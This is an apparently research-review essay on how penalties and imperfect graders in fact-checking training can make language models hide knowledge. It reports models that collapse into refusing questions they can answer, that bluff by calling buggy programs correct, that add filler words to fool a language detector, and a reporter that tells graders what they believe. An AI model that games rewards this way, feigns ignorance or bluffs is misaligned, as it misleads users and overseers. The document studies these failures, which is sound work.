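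| Grader | Estimated *v* | Confidence needed when λ = 1 | Confidence needed when λ = 3 | Penalty above which silence pays even at certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering checker (Gull and colleagues) | 0.999 | 50% | 75% | about 1,000 |
| VeriScore with web search (Amatya and colleagues) | 0.68 | 74% | no level is enough | 2.1 |
| Wikipedia passages (Amatya and colleagues) | 0.4 | no level is enough | no level is enough | 0.7 |

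These confirmation rates are rough, but they differ widely between graders. A penalty that is harmless with the engineering checker would make silence the best policy for every claim if the grader relied on the Wikipedia passages.

The value of *v* also varies between claims. A grader with an average *v* of 0.68 may confirm nearly everything about heads of state and very little about village schools. The same penalty could then discourage a model from making statements about village schools but not about heads of state, even if it knew both subjects equally well. The model wouldn't need any notion of *v* to learn this, because statements about the schools would score lower during training.

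Scores for long answers often have no explicit penalty, but they can still favour leaving claims out. Under a precision score such as FActScore's, adding a claim raises the expected score only if the claim's chance of being confirmed is higher than the precision of the rest of the answer. A claim with a 50% chance raises the expected score of a biography in which the grader supports 40% of the claims, but lowers it if the grader supports 90%. The threshold rises as the answer becomes more precise, and the highest-scoring biography might contain only one sentence that is very likely to be confirmed.

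With no penalty and a point for each confirmed answer, a model never scores higher by staying silent, but a low *v* can still distort what it says. Suppose a model considers one answer 70% likely to be true and another 25% likely, and the grader confirms true answers of the first kind 30% of the time and true answers of the second kind 95% of the time. The first answer earns 0.21 points on average and the second about 0.24, so the model would score higher by giving the answer it thinks is probably wrong.

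### Scoring unresolved claims as zero

An alternative is to score an unresolved claim the same as silence and deduct points only for claims that the evidence contradicts. Suppose the grader confirms true claims at rate *v*, refutes false ones at rate *r*, and never confirms a false claim or refutes a true one. The expected score for speaking is then *pv* − λ(1 − *p*)*r*.

If the grader settles true and false claims equally often, *v* and *r* are equal, and the average score becomes *v*[*p* − λ(1 − *p*)]. Multiplying by *v* makes the score smaller but can't change its sign, so speaking scores better than silence under the same condition as with a perfect grader. The obscure claim that was 99% likely to be true now averages +0.29 instead of −0.41. A weak grader still slows learning, because most claims score zero whether they are true or false, but it no longer pushes the model towards silence.

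The scoring rule can reward invented claims when the grader catches falsehoods less often than it confirms truths. Suppose a model invents a claim that has a 20% chance of being true. The grader would confirm it 30% of the time if it is true and refute it 5% of the time if it is false. With a penalty of 1, the claim's expected score is 0.2 × 0.3 − 0.8 × 0.05, or +0.02. This is slightly better than the score for silence, even though four out of five such claims are false.

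Such an imbalance is likely for many kinds of claims. A library catalogue can confirm that a person wrote a memoir, but few sources list the memoirs a person did not write, so a made-up title will usually remain unresolved. The same is true of an invented donation to charity or an invented childhood friend. For a date of birth, the two rates should be similar, because a source that confirms the right date also contradicts every wrong one.

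The following table compares the average scores for the three claims at a penalty of 1. The grader never confirms a false claim or refutes a true one.

| Claim | Chance of being true | Truths confirmed | Falsehoods refuted | Score from a perfect grader | Unresolved counted as wrong | Unresolved scored as zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly certain but obscure | 99% | 30% | 30% | +0.98 | −0.41 | +0.29 |
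| Shaky but easy to check | 60% | 95% | 95% | +0.20 | +0.14 | +0.19 |
| Probably invented and hard to refute | 20% | 30% | 5% | −0.60 | −0.88 | +0.02 |

Counting unresolved claims as wrong penalizes true claims that are too obscure to verify, but scoring them as zero leaves invented claims unpenalized. Which mistake does more damage depends on how many claims of each kind the model makes.

### The case for the penalty

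A defender of the penalty can accept everything above about the obscure claim and still argue that such claims are rare. The grader has no access to the model's confidence, so it has to give every unresolved claim the same score.

Let π be the share of these unresolved claims that are true. A perfect grader would give each true claim 1 point and take λ points off for each false one, so the average score would be π − λ(1 − π). This is negative whenever π is below λ/(1 + λ), which is Chow's threshold applied to the whole group of claims instead of a single answer. With a penalty of 1, the average is negative if more than half of the claims are false.

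The available checks often suggest that more than half of unsupported statements are false. Min and colleagues rechecked thirty statements that had been labeled unsupported and found support for only three. If the others were false, then π, the share that were true, was 0.1, and the statements deserved an average score of −0.8, close to the full penalty of −1. Scoring them zero would have been a much larger error than scoring them −1.

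In the VeriScore audit, both annotators found support for 35% of the rejected claims. If the rest were false, the correct average score for the rejected claims would be −0.3, which is closer to zero than to −1. With a penalty of 1, the full penalty is closer than zero to the correct average only when π is below 0.25. The base rate can therefore justify some penalty without justifying one as large as for a refuted claim. Both samples are small and mix refuted claims with unresolved ones, so neither is conclusive.

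The penalty can also be defended because it removes the gain from inventing details that no source will contradict. If those details scored zero, a model would lose nothing by adding them, and any reward for detail would raise its score.

But a score that is fair on average can be very inaccurate for particular claims. The model often has information about which of its claims are likely to be true, but the grader ignores it and applies the same average penalty to every claim it can't confirm. An unconfirmed claim with a 99% chance of being true therefore loses as much as a wild guess. The penalty is easier to defend as an estimate for a set of finished answers than as a reward, because a reward changes which claims the model makes.

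### Why the share of true claims changes

Suppose a model makes 1,000 claims before training. Of these, 500 are invented and false. Another 250 are true claims about familiar subjects, which the grader confirms 90% of the time. The other 250 are true claims about obscure subjects, which it confirms 30% of the time. The grader never confirms or refutes an invented claim, and it deducts a point for every unresolved claim.

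At first the grader confirms 300 claims and leaves 700 unresolved. Of those 700, 200 are true, so π is about 0.29 and the unresolved claims would average −0.43 if they were scored on their truth. An overseer who audited the model at this stage would have good reason to penalize unresolved claims.

The model's total score is 300 − 700, or −400. If it stops inventing claims, the total rises to +100. The 200 claims that remain unresolved are now all true, so π is 1, but each still loses a point. The model can therefore raise its total to +200 by dropping the obscure subjects. It then makes only 250 claims, and the grader confirms 90% of them, up from 30% at the start. An overseer who sees only these percentages can't tell that the first change removed 500 false claims while the second removed 250 true ones.

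Scoring unresolved claims as zero moves π in the opposite direction. In the same example, the model would lose no points for inventing claims. It could also gain points by adding more claims like the earlier one with a 20% chance of being true. Among 1,000 such claims, the grader would confirm 60, refute 40 and leave 900 unresolved. Only 140 of those 900 would be true, so π would be about 0.16.

Penalizing unresolved claims leads the model to invent fewer of them, until the penalty is no longer justified for those that remain. If unresolved claims score zero instead, the model invents more of them, until a penalty would be justified. Because π changes in this way during training, an estimate made beforehand is a poor guide to which rule is right later. The overseer could keep measuring π by checking samples of unresolved claims more thoroughly, but has no way to measure it for claims that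 can't be checked.

Real models may not follow these paths. The example assumes that a model can tell what it has made up from what it knows, and that it learns to drop one kind of claim without the other. Experiments would need to test whether training does this.

### Standards of truthfulness and the official view

The same dilemma arises in public policy. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt et al., 2021) proposes that society hold AI systems to standards of truthfulness, with some bodies certifying systems before release and others ruling on complaints afterwards. The standards would target "negligent falsehoods", statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that an AI system could feasibly have recognized as such. They would almost never require a system to reveal anything, so it could almost always meet them by staying silent.

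The case for standards is based on the harm that could occur without them. People who believe an AI system's false statements are misinformed, and people who learn to distrust the system lose the benefit of its true statements too. They could check each statement themselves, but checking many takes a lot of effort. Evans and colleagues also worry that a system could lie in private conversations to the people who know least about a topic and tell experts the truth, so the people best able to expose the lie would never hear it. They doubt that competition between companies would solve the problem, partly because customers can't detect every falsehood and so can't reliably pay to avoid them.

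Evans and colleagues see a difficulty for their own proposal when an AI system understands a topic better than its evaluators do. If the evaluators penalize claims they can't verify, users lose the benefit of the system's better understanding. If the evaluators assume such claims are correct, the system can lie freely. In 2021 Evans and colleagues did not consider this a problem yet, because groups of human experts could still outperform AI on almost all questions. That argument is weaker now, because Huang and colleagues found that specialists need help from AI checkers to judge some claims in their own fields reliably.

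The proposed standard is milder than FActScore's rule because it depends on how likely a statement is to be false, not on whether anyone has confirmed it. For example, evaluators can't look up the weather on a particular day next year, but they can compare a forecast with what is normal for the place. They would estimate π for each kind of claim instead of applying one figure to everything. A plausible claim could then pass without a source, but evaluators might still reject a true claim that seemed improbable to them. Comparing it with the judgments of other AI systems would not help if those systems were missing the same fact.

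For questions that evaluators don't know how to settle, such as the effect of minimum wages on employment, *Truthful AI* suggests penalizing overconfident statements and allowing sufficiently cautious ones. A system could even state that the Earth seems flat to it, provided it added that almost every scientist disagrees. This protects unpopular claims from punishment, but a model may still stop making them. If a cautious claim scores zero, the same as silence, a score based only on truthfulness gives the model no incentive to make it. Evans and colleagues also expect users to find constant caveats irritating and developers to respond by building systems that use fewer. Claims that are acceptable only with a caveat could then be among the first to disappear.

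The most serious objection is that standards of truth could be used to enforce an official view. Evans and colleagues raise it themselves, comparing a central authority on true speech to the Ministry of Truth in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Politicians might appoint sympathetic judges, for example. Later rulings might rely on those judges' early mistakes as precedents, or on AI systems the same judges had certified as truthful, so the mistakes could last a long time.

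The calculation with *v* shows that this could happen without anyone intending to censor. Suppose a grader accepts evidence only from approved sources, as the annotators did in the Japanese study by Niwa and colleagues. True claims missing from those sources have a low *v*. If the grader penalizes unresolved claims, a model can score higher by omitting these true claims, however certain it is of them. Scoring unresolved claims as zero removes this pressure, but it doesn't help when the approved sources contradict a true claim, because the grader then marks the claim false and penalizes it under either rule.

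Evans and colleagues reply that rules for AI speech will probably develop anyway, so careful thought now makes bad rules less likely. They think a system should be free to say that official evaluators would probably call a claim false, and then make the claim so that the evaluators can reassess it. They would see a ban on expressing certain opinions, even with caveats attached, as a warning sign. They also suggest dividing the work among several bodies, or decentralizing it as Wikipedia does, so that no single group can easily take control.

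Using several graders can also raise *v*. Suppose two graders work independently, each confirms 30% of true claims, and confirmation by either is enough. Together they confirm 51% of true claims. With a penalty of 1, that is just enough for a claim with a 99% chance of being true to score better on average than silence. The gain would be smaller if both graders searched the same sources, and two graders would also have more chances to confirm a false claim.

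Evans and colleagues would also have evaluators mark many judgments as provisional and keep reviewing them, even when no system has repeated the claim, so that an early mistake doesn't permanently deter AI systems from making a true claim. If the claim turned out to be true, the evaluators could remove or reverse the penalty where feasible. Refunding a fine is easier than reversing a training reward, which has already changed the model's parameters. Correcting the recorded score does not change them back. The developer would have to train the model again with the corrected verdict, and would first need a record of the claim, since the model may no longer produce it.

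## Does training silence knowledge that a model has?

Even if a scoring rule rewards silence more than answering, training may not make a model silent. To detect suppression, an experimenter has to check both that the model has stopped giving an answer and that it still could. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* and found that penalties for wrong answers can silence a model on questions that it still gets right when forced to answer. Their grader was accurate, so this is only indirect evidence about claims that a grader can't check.

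### Silence on questions a model can answer

Che and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model from Alibaba, on short trivia questions. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer lost λ points and a refusal earned nothing. Kalai and colleagues recommend this kind of rule. The first word of the model's reply had to either start an answer or end the reply as a refusal, so the researchers could measure the exact probability that the model would answer.

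The training questions mixed some that the model usually got right with others that it usually got wrong, in proportions that made answering everything a losing policy. Che and colleagues also tracked 500 other questions that the model answered very accurately. Before training, the model's median probability of answering these was 1.000. In all three runs, the median fell to 0.008 or less within ten training steps and to 0.00002 or less by step 8,000.

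The model could still produce the correct answers. When the researchers forced it to answer each question 256 times, it was right 94% to 97% of the time throughout training. In each run, they could show with 95% confidence that its chance of being right stayed above Chow's threshold on at least 432 of the 500 questions. Above that threshold, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining, so the model was losing points it could have earned when it abstained on these questions.

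To find the cause, Che and colleagues repeated each run, removing only the effect of the rewards and penalties for questions the model usually got wrong. The median probability of answering the known questions then stayed at 1.000 in all three runs, so the penalties on hard questions had made the model withhold answers to easy ones.

### How the losses spread

Two forces act on the model's tendency to answer a question. The reward pushes the tendency up if answering earns points on average, and down if it loses them. The other force is the anchor, the part of the training objective that keeps the model close to its original version. Let *a* be the probability that the model answers, and let *g* be the log-odds of answering, a number that is zero when *a* is one half and keeps falling as *a* approaches zero. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, the combined push on *g* is

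*a*(1 − *a*) × [*p* − λ(1 − *p*) − β(*g* − *g*₀)],

where *g*₀ is the starting value of *g* and β is the strength of the anchor. The part *p* − λ(1 − *p*) is the average score for answering, and β(*g* − *g*₀) is the anchor's pull.

The factor *a*(1 − *a*) multiplies both the reward's push and the anchor's. It is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.00002 when *a* is 0.00002. Both pushes shrink as *a* approaches zero, so a model that has stopped answering barely moves in either direction. At the end of a collapsed run, Che and colleagues measured the size of the reward's push as 0 and the anchor's as less than a billionth. In the matching control run, the reward's push was 108.

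The anchor does little to keep the model from reaching this point, because its penalty for silence is very small. If a model starts out answering 88% of questions, as in the simulations by Che and colleagues, and then stops answering completely, it ends up about 2.1 units from the original model by the usual measure of distance. With a typical β of 0.01, the penalty for that distance is only 0.02 points per question.

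Easy questions suffer too, even though answering them earns points, because a real model uses the same internal signals to decide whether to answer many different questions. If it could adjust its tendency to answer each question separately, the easy ones would recover, and Che and colleagues prove that such a model would end up close to Chow's rule. Suppose instead that a real model has a 90% chance of being right on half of the questions and a 20% chance on the rest, and that the penalty is 4.5. Answering an easy question gains 0.45 points on average, answering a hard one loses 3.4, and answering everything loses about 1.5 per question. The model can therefore raise its score quickly by becoming less willing to answer anything. By the time training could teach it to tell the two groups apart, it hardly ever answers, and training barely changes its behavior.

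Che and colleagues simulated this mixture. When the internal signal separated the two groups well, the best policy answered 47% of the questions and scored about 0.2 points per question. Training instead produced a policy that answered none and scored zero. With a penalty of 1, answering everything would score 0.1 points per question, and the simulated model did not collapse into answering none.

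A developer watching the reward would see it rise from below zero towards zero, which looks like progress. Coverage, the share of questions the model answers, falls at the same time, but the developer would notice only if they tracked it separately.

Che and colleagues also ran the experiment once on the 7-billion-parameter version of the model. Before training, this model declined about half of the questions it could answer when offered the option to refuse. Training reduced its probability of answering the known questions to around 0.0001, where it stayed for roughly 6,000 steps. The probability then recovered between steps 6,300 and 7,900. The median returned to 1.0, but the mean reached only 0.65, so the model was still refusing some of the known questions. The theory allows for this recovery because the model can slowly learn to separate easy from hard questions even while it rarely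 answers. The 1.5B model showed no sign of recovery by step 8,000.

Some training methods also change the penalty that the model experiences. GRPO, a widely used one, compares several replies to the same question and divides the differences in reward by their spread. Suppose that seven of eight replies are refusals and the eighth is a wrong answer. After the division, the wrong answer scores about −2.6 whether the penalty is 1 or 9, because a larger penalty also makes the spread larger. A single right answer among seven refusals scores +2.6. Once answers are rare, training therefore behaves as if the penalty were 1, and it favours answering whenever the model is more than 50% likely to be right. Che and colleagues confirmed this by training a small answering switch on top of a frozen model. When answers were rare, penalties of 1, 4 and 9 had the same effect. (Their runs on full models used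 a method without this division.)

### How far the result reaches

The experiment was limited to one family of models, which had to choose between answering and refusing with their first word, whereas chatbots can refuse in many ways and at any point in a reply. Che and colleagues also chose the training questions so that answering everything would lose points, as their theory requires. That condition may be common, though, since they report that at least 33 of the more than 36 leading models on a 2025 knowledge test scored below zero with a penalty of 1.

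The experiment's main limitation is that the grader knew the right answers, so the model lost points for wrong answers but never for correct ones that the grader couldn't confirm. The experiment therefore shows that training a model to withhold errors can also make it withhold knowledge, but it doesn't show that penalizing unverifiable true claims has this effect.

In theory, if a weaker grader counts unconfirmed claims as wrong, *pv* replaces *p* in the formula. Suppose that the penalty is 3. Claims about famous subjects are 95% likely to be true, and the grader confirms 95% of the true ones, so they earn 0.61 points on average. Claims about obscure subjects are 99% likely to be true, but the grader confirms only 30% of the true ones, so they lose 1.81 points on average. If more than about a quarter of the claims are about obscure subjects, a model that makes every claim loses points on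 average, even though almost all of its claims are true. The model could then learn to stay silent on famous subjects as well as obscure ones. Che and colleagues did not test this case.

### The abstention trap

Models can collapse into frequent abstention even without a special refusal word. *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on factual questions and let them say in their own words that they didn't know. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer lost 1 and abstaining earned 0. The models soon abstained much more often, and their accuracy fell.

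Gao and colleagues traced this to the groups of replies that GRPO compares. Early in training, most groups that gave the model any signal about abstaining contained only wrong answers and abstentions. With no right answer to outscore it, an abstention in such a group always scores above average, so training makes abstaining more likely. They call this the "abstention trap". In the runs with the smallest batches, the model came to abstain on every question. All its replies then earned the same reward, so it had nothing left to learn from.

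In the main comparison, models trained with the same rule could still answer questions but gave fewer correct answers. The table shows the 8-billion-parameter Llama model before and after training. It trained only on general-knowledge questions, and the other two tests measure how far the change spread.

| Test | Correct before | Correct after | Wrong before | Wrong after | Abstained after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
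| General knowledge (NaturalQuestions) | 38.7% | 34.9% | 55.3% | 11.5% | 53.6% |
| Biomedical questions (BioASQ) | 55.8% | 39.0% | 43.9% | 4.0% | 57.0% |
| Varied reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard) | 64.3% | 53.4% | 33.6% | 18.5% | 28.1% |

On general knowledge, most of the questions the model began to refuse were ones it had been getting wrong, which is what a penalty is meant to achieve. The biomedical results were less favourable, with correct answers falling by 16.8 percentage points while abstentions rose by 56.7. If none of the model's other answers changed, about 30% of the newly refused questions were ones it used to get right. Accuracy on grade-school mathematics, however, rose slightly. Gao and colleagues did not force the models to answer, so some of the missing correct answers may have been lucky guesses, or knowledge the models had lost rather than withheld.

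Their remedy is to reward abstention only when it seems justified. The model writes several replies to a question. If at least one is right, the question counts as solvable, and abstaining loses a point. If none is right, abstaining earns a point. Training also starts with a stage that mostly rewards right answers and does little to encourage abstention. The resulting Llama model answered 57.7% of the biomedical questions correctly and 9.5% incorrectly, so it avoided most of the errors without losing any of its original accuracy.

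However, this remedy could make suppression worse when the grader can't confirm some truths. Suppose a model gives the same true answer in every reply and the grader confirms none of them. The question then counts as unsolvable, and the model earns a point for saying that it doesn't know. The remedy protects knowledge when the grader has an answer key, but here it would reward the model for hiding a true answer that the grader lacks.

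### Small changes in the reward

Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, varied the reward for abstaining instead of the penalty for errors. They trained IBM's 2-billion-parameter Granite model and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. A right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1. The third column below gives the average score each model would get by answering every question, calculated from its accuracy before training.

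| Model | Reward for abstaining | Score for answering everything | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 2B | −0.5 | −0.06 | 49.1% | 50.8% | 0% |
| Granite 2B | −0.25 | −0.06 | 46.4% | 46.4% | 7% |
| Granite 2B | 0 | −0.06 | 15% | 6% | 78% |
| Granite 2B | 0.3 | −0.06 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen 4B | −0.5 | +0.35 | 60.6% | 39.3% | 0% |
| Qwen 4B | −0.25 | +0.35 | 60.0% | 33.3% | 6.5% |
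| Qwen 4B | 0 | +0.35 | 55.7% | 27.0% | 16% |
| Qwen 4B | 0.3 | +0.35 | 48.0% | 10.3% | 41% |

Granite came to abstain on most questions only in the two settings where abstaining earns a higher reward than answering everything. The theory of Che and colleagues would predict this, although Jha and colleagues did not set out to test it. The stronger Qwen model never reached that point and became cautious more gradually.

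Some of the correct answers Granite stopped giving must have been guesses, because each question had four options. If it knew some answers and guessed at random on the rest, its original accuracy of 46.8% implies it knew about 29%. At an abstention reward of 0 it got only 15% right, so it probably stopped giving about half of the answers it knew. This estimate is rough because the test had only about 100 questions.

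On difficult mathematics problems, where the model writes its own answer, Granite did not learn to abstain with an abstention reward of −0.25. It had abstained on only 0.03% of the problems before training, and reinforcement learning has little chance to strengthen a reply that the model almost never produces. Jha and colleagues then added a preliminary round of training in which the model practised saying "I don't know" to problems it had got wrong. After further training with an abstention reward of 0, it abstained on 96.1% of the problems and solved 1.9%, down from 46% originally. The same two steps led it to abstain on only 7% of the medical questions, so the preliminary round does not always cause widespread abstention.

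### The same reward with opposite results

The training method KnowRL gives 2 points for a right answer, takes away 1 for a wrong one and gives 1 for a refusal, so answering scores higher on average than refusing only if the model has more than a two-thirds chance of being right. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* reports five attempts to retrain a model this way. In four, the model was refusing 97% to 100% of the questions by the last fifth of training. In the other, the refusal rate stayed near 0.2%.

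All five runs used essentially the same reward. The run that kept answering had both a preliminary round of supervised training and the low learning rate from the original paper, and each of the other four lacked at least one of these. Amatya and colleagues also found and fixed an error in the part of the reward that checks facts, but a run with the fix still collapsed.

The surviving run shows that training does not always lead to the highest-scoring behaviour. Its average reward was about −0.64, although refusing every question would have earned a full point from the main part of the reward. The preliminary round may have helped by leaving fewer refusals for reinforcement learning to strengthen. In a separate check, it reduced refusals from 22.7% to 3.7%. But the run lasted only 150 steps and might have collapsed later.

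On 500 questions from SimpleQA, the released KnowRL model's refusals rose from 10.2% to 93.0%. Its reported accuracy also rose, from 2.0% to 5.7%, because the metric excludes refused questions, but the number of correct answers fell from nine to two. Most of the new refusals were appropriate, since the model had been getting almost everything wrong, but someone who saw only the accuracy figure would think the model knew more than before.

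### Why training often survives a faulty grader

None of these experiments involved a grader that systematically rejected true answers. Other researchers have trained models with faulty graders, and many of their results are reassuring. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained a model to write short programs and deliberately corrupted its rewards. They picked problems at random and reversed the test results for every attempt at them, so that programs that passed all their tests counted as failures and the rest counted as successes. When they did this 20% of the time, the model's final score stayed within one percentage point of the 89% it reached with correct rewards. At 30% the score was about two points lower, and from 40% upwards it was much lower.

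Random grading errors partly cancel out. If the grader reverses its verdict with probability *e*, the average learning signal is 1 − 2*e* times the correct one. At an error rate of 30%, the signal has 40% of its normal strength but still points in the right direction. If the grader only makes false negatives, right answers get an average reward of *v* and wrong answers get nothing, so right answers keep their advantage as long as *v* is above zero.

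Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies in *Checking the Checkers* and reached a similar conclusion. Random errors mostly slow learning, although they can also lower final accuracy when the training budget is limited. Tolerance varies between models. In one of the studies, a Qwen model scored 72% on a mathematics test after training with 40% of its rewards reversed, compared with 76% after clean training. A Llama model collapsed when 30% of its rewards were reversed.

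Errors from real graders do not always harm training either. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) used twelve AI graders of varying quality to train models on medical, legal and financial tasks. Three expensive AI judges then scored the trained models. On one set of medical tasks, a model scored 0.45 after training with the free-to-download Gemma 4 26B as its grader and 0.46 with the much stronger Grok 4.20. Gemma's grading cost about 45 cents per thousand tasks, compared with $133 for one of the expensive judges. Very weak graders could still do harm, and one left the smallest model worse than before training.

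We can learn little about suppression from this evidence, because the expensive judges also decided what counted as a good final answer. If a training grader and the judges had all failed to recognize the same true claim, a model could have stopped making that claim without scoring lower.

There is also a more general reason not to apply these results to refusals. In the programming experiment, the model could not earn reward by declining, so the errors only affected which programs it learned to prefer. Random false negatives cancel out when the model chooses between two answers, but if it can also abstain, they favor abstaining because they lower only the score for answering.

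### When the errors follow a pattern

A grader's false negatives often follow a pattern. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a grader without an answer key rejected 0.6% of correct solutions to the easiest quarter of problems and 49% of correct solutions to the hardest quarter. Another study found that when a checker rejects one correct solution to a problem, it tends to reject others to the same problem. A model may learn to avoid errors that follow a pattern, which it can't do when they are random.

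The closest experiment to a direct test is by Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained two models to add and subtract decimal numbers, using a grader that rejected a known class of correct answers. In the most extreme version, the grader rejected every answer in English, so the models received almost no reward at first. Both eventually learned to do the sums. The Qwen model switched to Chinese, while OLMo added repeated English words that misled the language detector. In a milder version, the grader rejected answers that used a common way of marking up formulas, and the models stopped using it. Training took longer than with a correct grader, but the models reached a similar final accuracy.

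These models kept their ability and changed how they expressed it, which is encouraging if a grader rejects answers only for their form. A model can't adapt this way when the grader lacks evidence for the fact itself, because every honest wording will fail. Egashira and colleagues discuss this case briefly, arguing that if a grader rejects every answer in a subject, training gives the model no useful signal there, so it stops improving in that subject. Gupta and Joshi list this among the experimental results, but Egashira and colleagues did not test it.

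Their argument also assumes that the model has to answer. If all its answers about a subject score the same, training would not favor any of them, and the knowledge may survive unused. If unconfirmed answers are penalized and the model can abstain, abstaining would score higher than any answer about that subject. None of the faulty-grader experiments described above let the model abstain, and Che and colleagues did but used an accurate grader. A direct test would combine a faulty grader with the option to abstain. The grader would reject true answers about one subject that the model knows well, and the experimenters would later force the model to answer questions about that subject and others.

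### Rewards that teach a model to bluff

A grader could instead give credit for claims that it can't check, but this can teach a model to make such claims when they are false. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) study a model that has to judge whether a short program is correct. If it reports a bug, it must give an input on which the program fails, which the grader can test. No test can prove that a program is correct, so the grader gives a fixed reward, *b*, whenever the model answers "correct". A confirmed bug earns *r*. When a program has a bug, the false answer "correct" always earns *b*, while reporting the bug earns *r* only if the model finds an input that exposes it.

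If the model finds such an input with probability *p*, honesty gets a higher average reward when *pr* is greater than *b*. Bottman and Oblomkov tested this on two programming models and on a logic task with the same structure. Most runs with *pr*/*b* well below 1 ended in persistent bluffing, but no run with a ratio above 1 did.

Close to the threshold, the outcome depended on whether the model improved quickly enough. A grader that checks the evidence rewards improvement, so *p* rises during training and may pass the threshold before the model stops trying. For comparison, a lottery rewarded honest verdicts at random, with the same average reward at the start, regardless of whether the evidence was valid. In nine matched pairs of runs below the threshold, all nine lottery runs ended in bluffing, while five of the nine runs with real checking stayed honest or recovered. A grader that can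 never confirm a certain kind of claim has the same weakness as the lottery, because the model earns no extra reward for getting better at those claims.

The same calculation applies to abstaining. Bottman and Oblomkov trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics, with 1 point for a right answer, a penalty for a wrong one and 0 points for "I don't know". Here abstaining has the certain payoff, and a model that collapses into it falsely claims not to know. The model solved about 70% of the problems before training. It kept answering when the penalty was about 3 points, but when the penalty was about 9, it answered at most 3% of the problems by the end of both runs. Under Chow's rule, it should still have answered any problem that it was more than 90% likely to solve.

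The grader in these runs had an answer key. With a penalty of 1, the ratio corresponding to *pr*/*b* would be about 1.4, well within the safe range. If the grader confirmed only half of the right answers, the ratio would fall to 0.7, lower than in the two runs that collapsed. The theory therefore predicts that a modest penalty could silence this model if the grader missed enough of its correct answers, but Bottman and Oblomkov did not test this.

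They found further evidence that training on one kind of question affects others. In one of the logic models, an update on problems where the unchecked verdict was right changed the model's verdicts on the remaining problems almost as much as an update on the remaining problems did. Large rewards for honesty could backfire for this reason. When the reward for confirmed bugs was three times the level at which honesty becomes worthwhile, the two programming models called only 45% and 52% of correct programs correct, down from 80% and 74%.

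Bottman and Oblomkov recommend starting with generous rewards for checked evidence and reducing them once the model has improved. On the harder version of the logic task, models trained this way gave the honest verdict at least 67% of the time. When models received the lower reward from the start, honesty fell to between 4% and 15% before partly recovering. Gao and colleagues also found that it helps to improve a model's ability to answer before encouraging caution.

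Finally, Bottman and Oblomkov examined ten models that had collapsed into bluffing on the easier version of the logic task. Before training, they had fitted a probe, a simple program that reads the right verdict from a model's internal activity. After the collapse, when given two problems with different right verdicts, the same probe still ranked them correctly 92% to 99% of the time, so the models still represented the difference between the two kinds of problem. However, the probe's scores had shifted, and with its original cutoff it gave the bluffing verdict on 55% to 98% of the problems where that verdict was wrong.

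## Would a model learn to report its beliefs or those of its grader?

A model can hide what it knows while still answering, as the bluffing models in the logic task did. A model that knows more than its grader could hide its knowledge more widely by telling the grader whatever the grader already believes. Preventing this is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. Most work on the problem is theoretical. The work doesn't deal specifically with graders that reject claims they can't check, but it can be extended to them in a few extra steps.

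### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond. The vault has a camera and many devices for stopping thieves, and the AI uses these devices in ways that people can't follow. Its predictor takes the video so far and a possible series of actions, and predicts what the camera would show next. The AI then carries out actions whose predicted video looks good to human judges.

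A video can look good because the diamond is safe, or because someone has tampered with the camera or left a fake in the diamond's place. If the predictor correctly predicts that a tampered camera will keep showing a diamond, it presumably represents the tampering somewhere in its calculations. People watching the video can't see the tampering, so it is inaccessible information in the sense Christiano had defined a year earlier.

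The obvious solution is to ask the predictor, so Christiano and colleagues add a reporter, a second output that reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" People train the reporter on cases they fully understand, such as those where a weak AI runs the vault and its attempts at tampering are easy to spot. They hope the reporter will also answer honestly when they can't tell what happened.

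This training could produce a direct translator, which finds the answer in the predictor's representation of the vault and puts it into human terms. If the predictor keeps track of what is at each point in space, the translator looks up where the diamond is and reports "in the vault" or "in a thief's bag". The training could also produce a human simulator, which works out what a person watching the predicted video would conclude. If a thief swaps the diamond for a perfect fake and each is asked whether the diamond is still in the vault, the translator answers "no" and the simulator answers "yes".

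On the training questions, people know what happened, so what they would conclude is true. The translator and the simulator then give the same answers and earn the same score, so the scores don't favour honesty. If people sometimes make mistakes, the scores favour the simulator, which gets full marks for copying the mistake while the translator loses points for the true answer. A grader that rejects Hibo Wardere's memoir because Wikipedia doesn't mention it makes this kind of mistake.

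### Attempts to favour the honest reporter

Christiano and colleagues test ideas through a game in which one player proposes a training method and another describes a possible situation where it would fail. They reject a method if they find one plausible failure, because they want a method that works however capable AI systems become. Their counterexamples therefore show that a method could fail, but not that it probably would.

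One proposal is to have a person run the vault and try to fool the people watching. This operator knows what happened and supplies the training answers. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred flaws that a person could find, and the operator exploits flaw 9. An observer thinks of flaws 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign that anyone has used them, and concludes that all is well. A reporter that simulates this observer gets the question wrong, while the translator gets it right.

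However, the reporter could simulate a more careful observer who checks all hundred flaws. This reporter would do as well as the translator in training, because a human operator can use only tricks that people understand. It would still fail if the AI later tampered with the camera through a physical effect that no person knows about. AI assistants could teach the operator new science, but ordinary training may discover some knowledge with less computation than any process that people can follow. The AI could then still know things that even the best-informed operator does not.

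The same reasoning applies to fact-checking. If developers replace a grader that reads Wikipedia with one that searches a national library, the new grader will reject fewer true claims. But a model could learn to simulate the better grader too, and developers could not tell this from its training scores.

Other proposals involve judging the reporter by how it works instead of by its answers. The human simulator needs a complete model of human reasoning, while the translator needs only a kind of dictionary, so a penalty on complexity might favour the translator. But if the predictor is very large and describes the world in terms of atoms or fields, the dictionary could be longer than the model of human reasoning. A penalty on computing time has a similar weakness, but Christiano and colleagues consider it more promising because the translator can reuse computations the predictor has already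 done.

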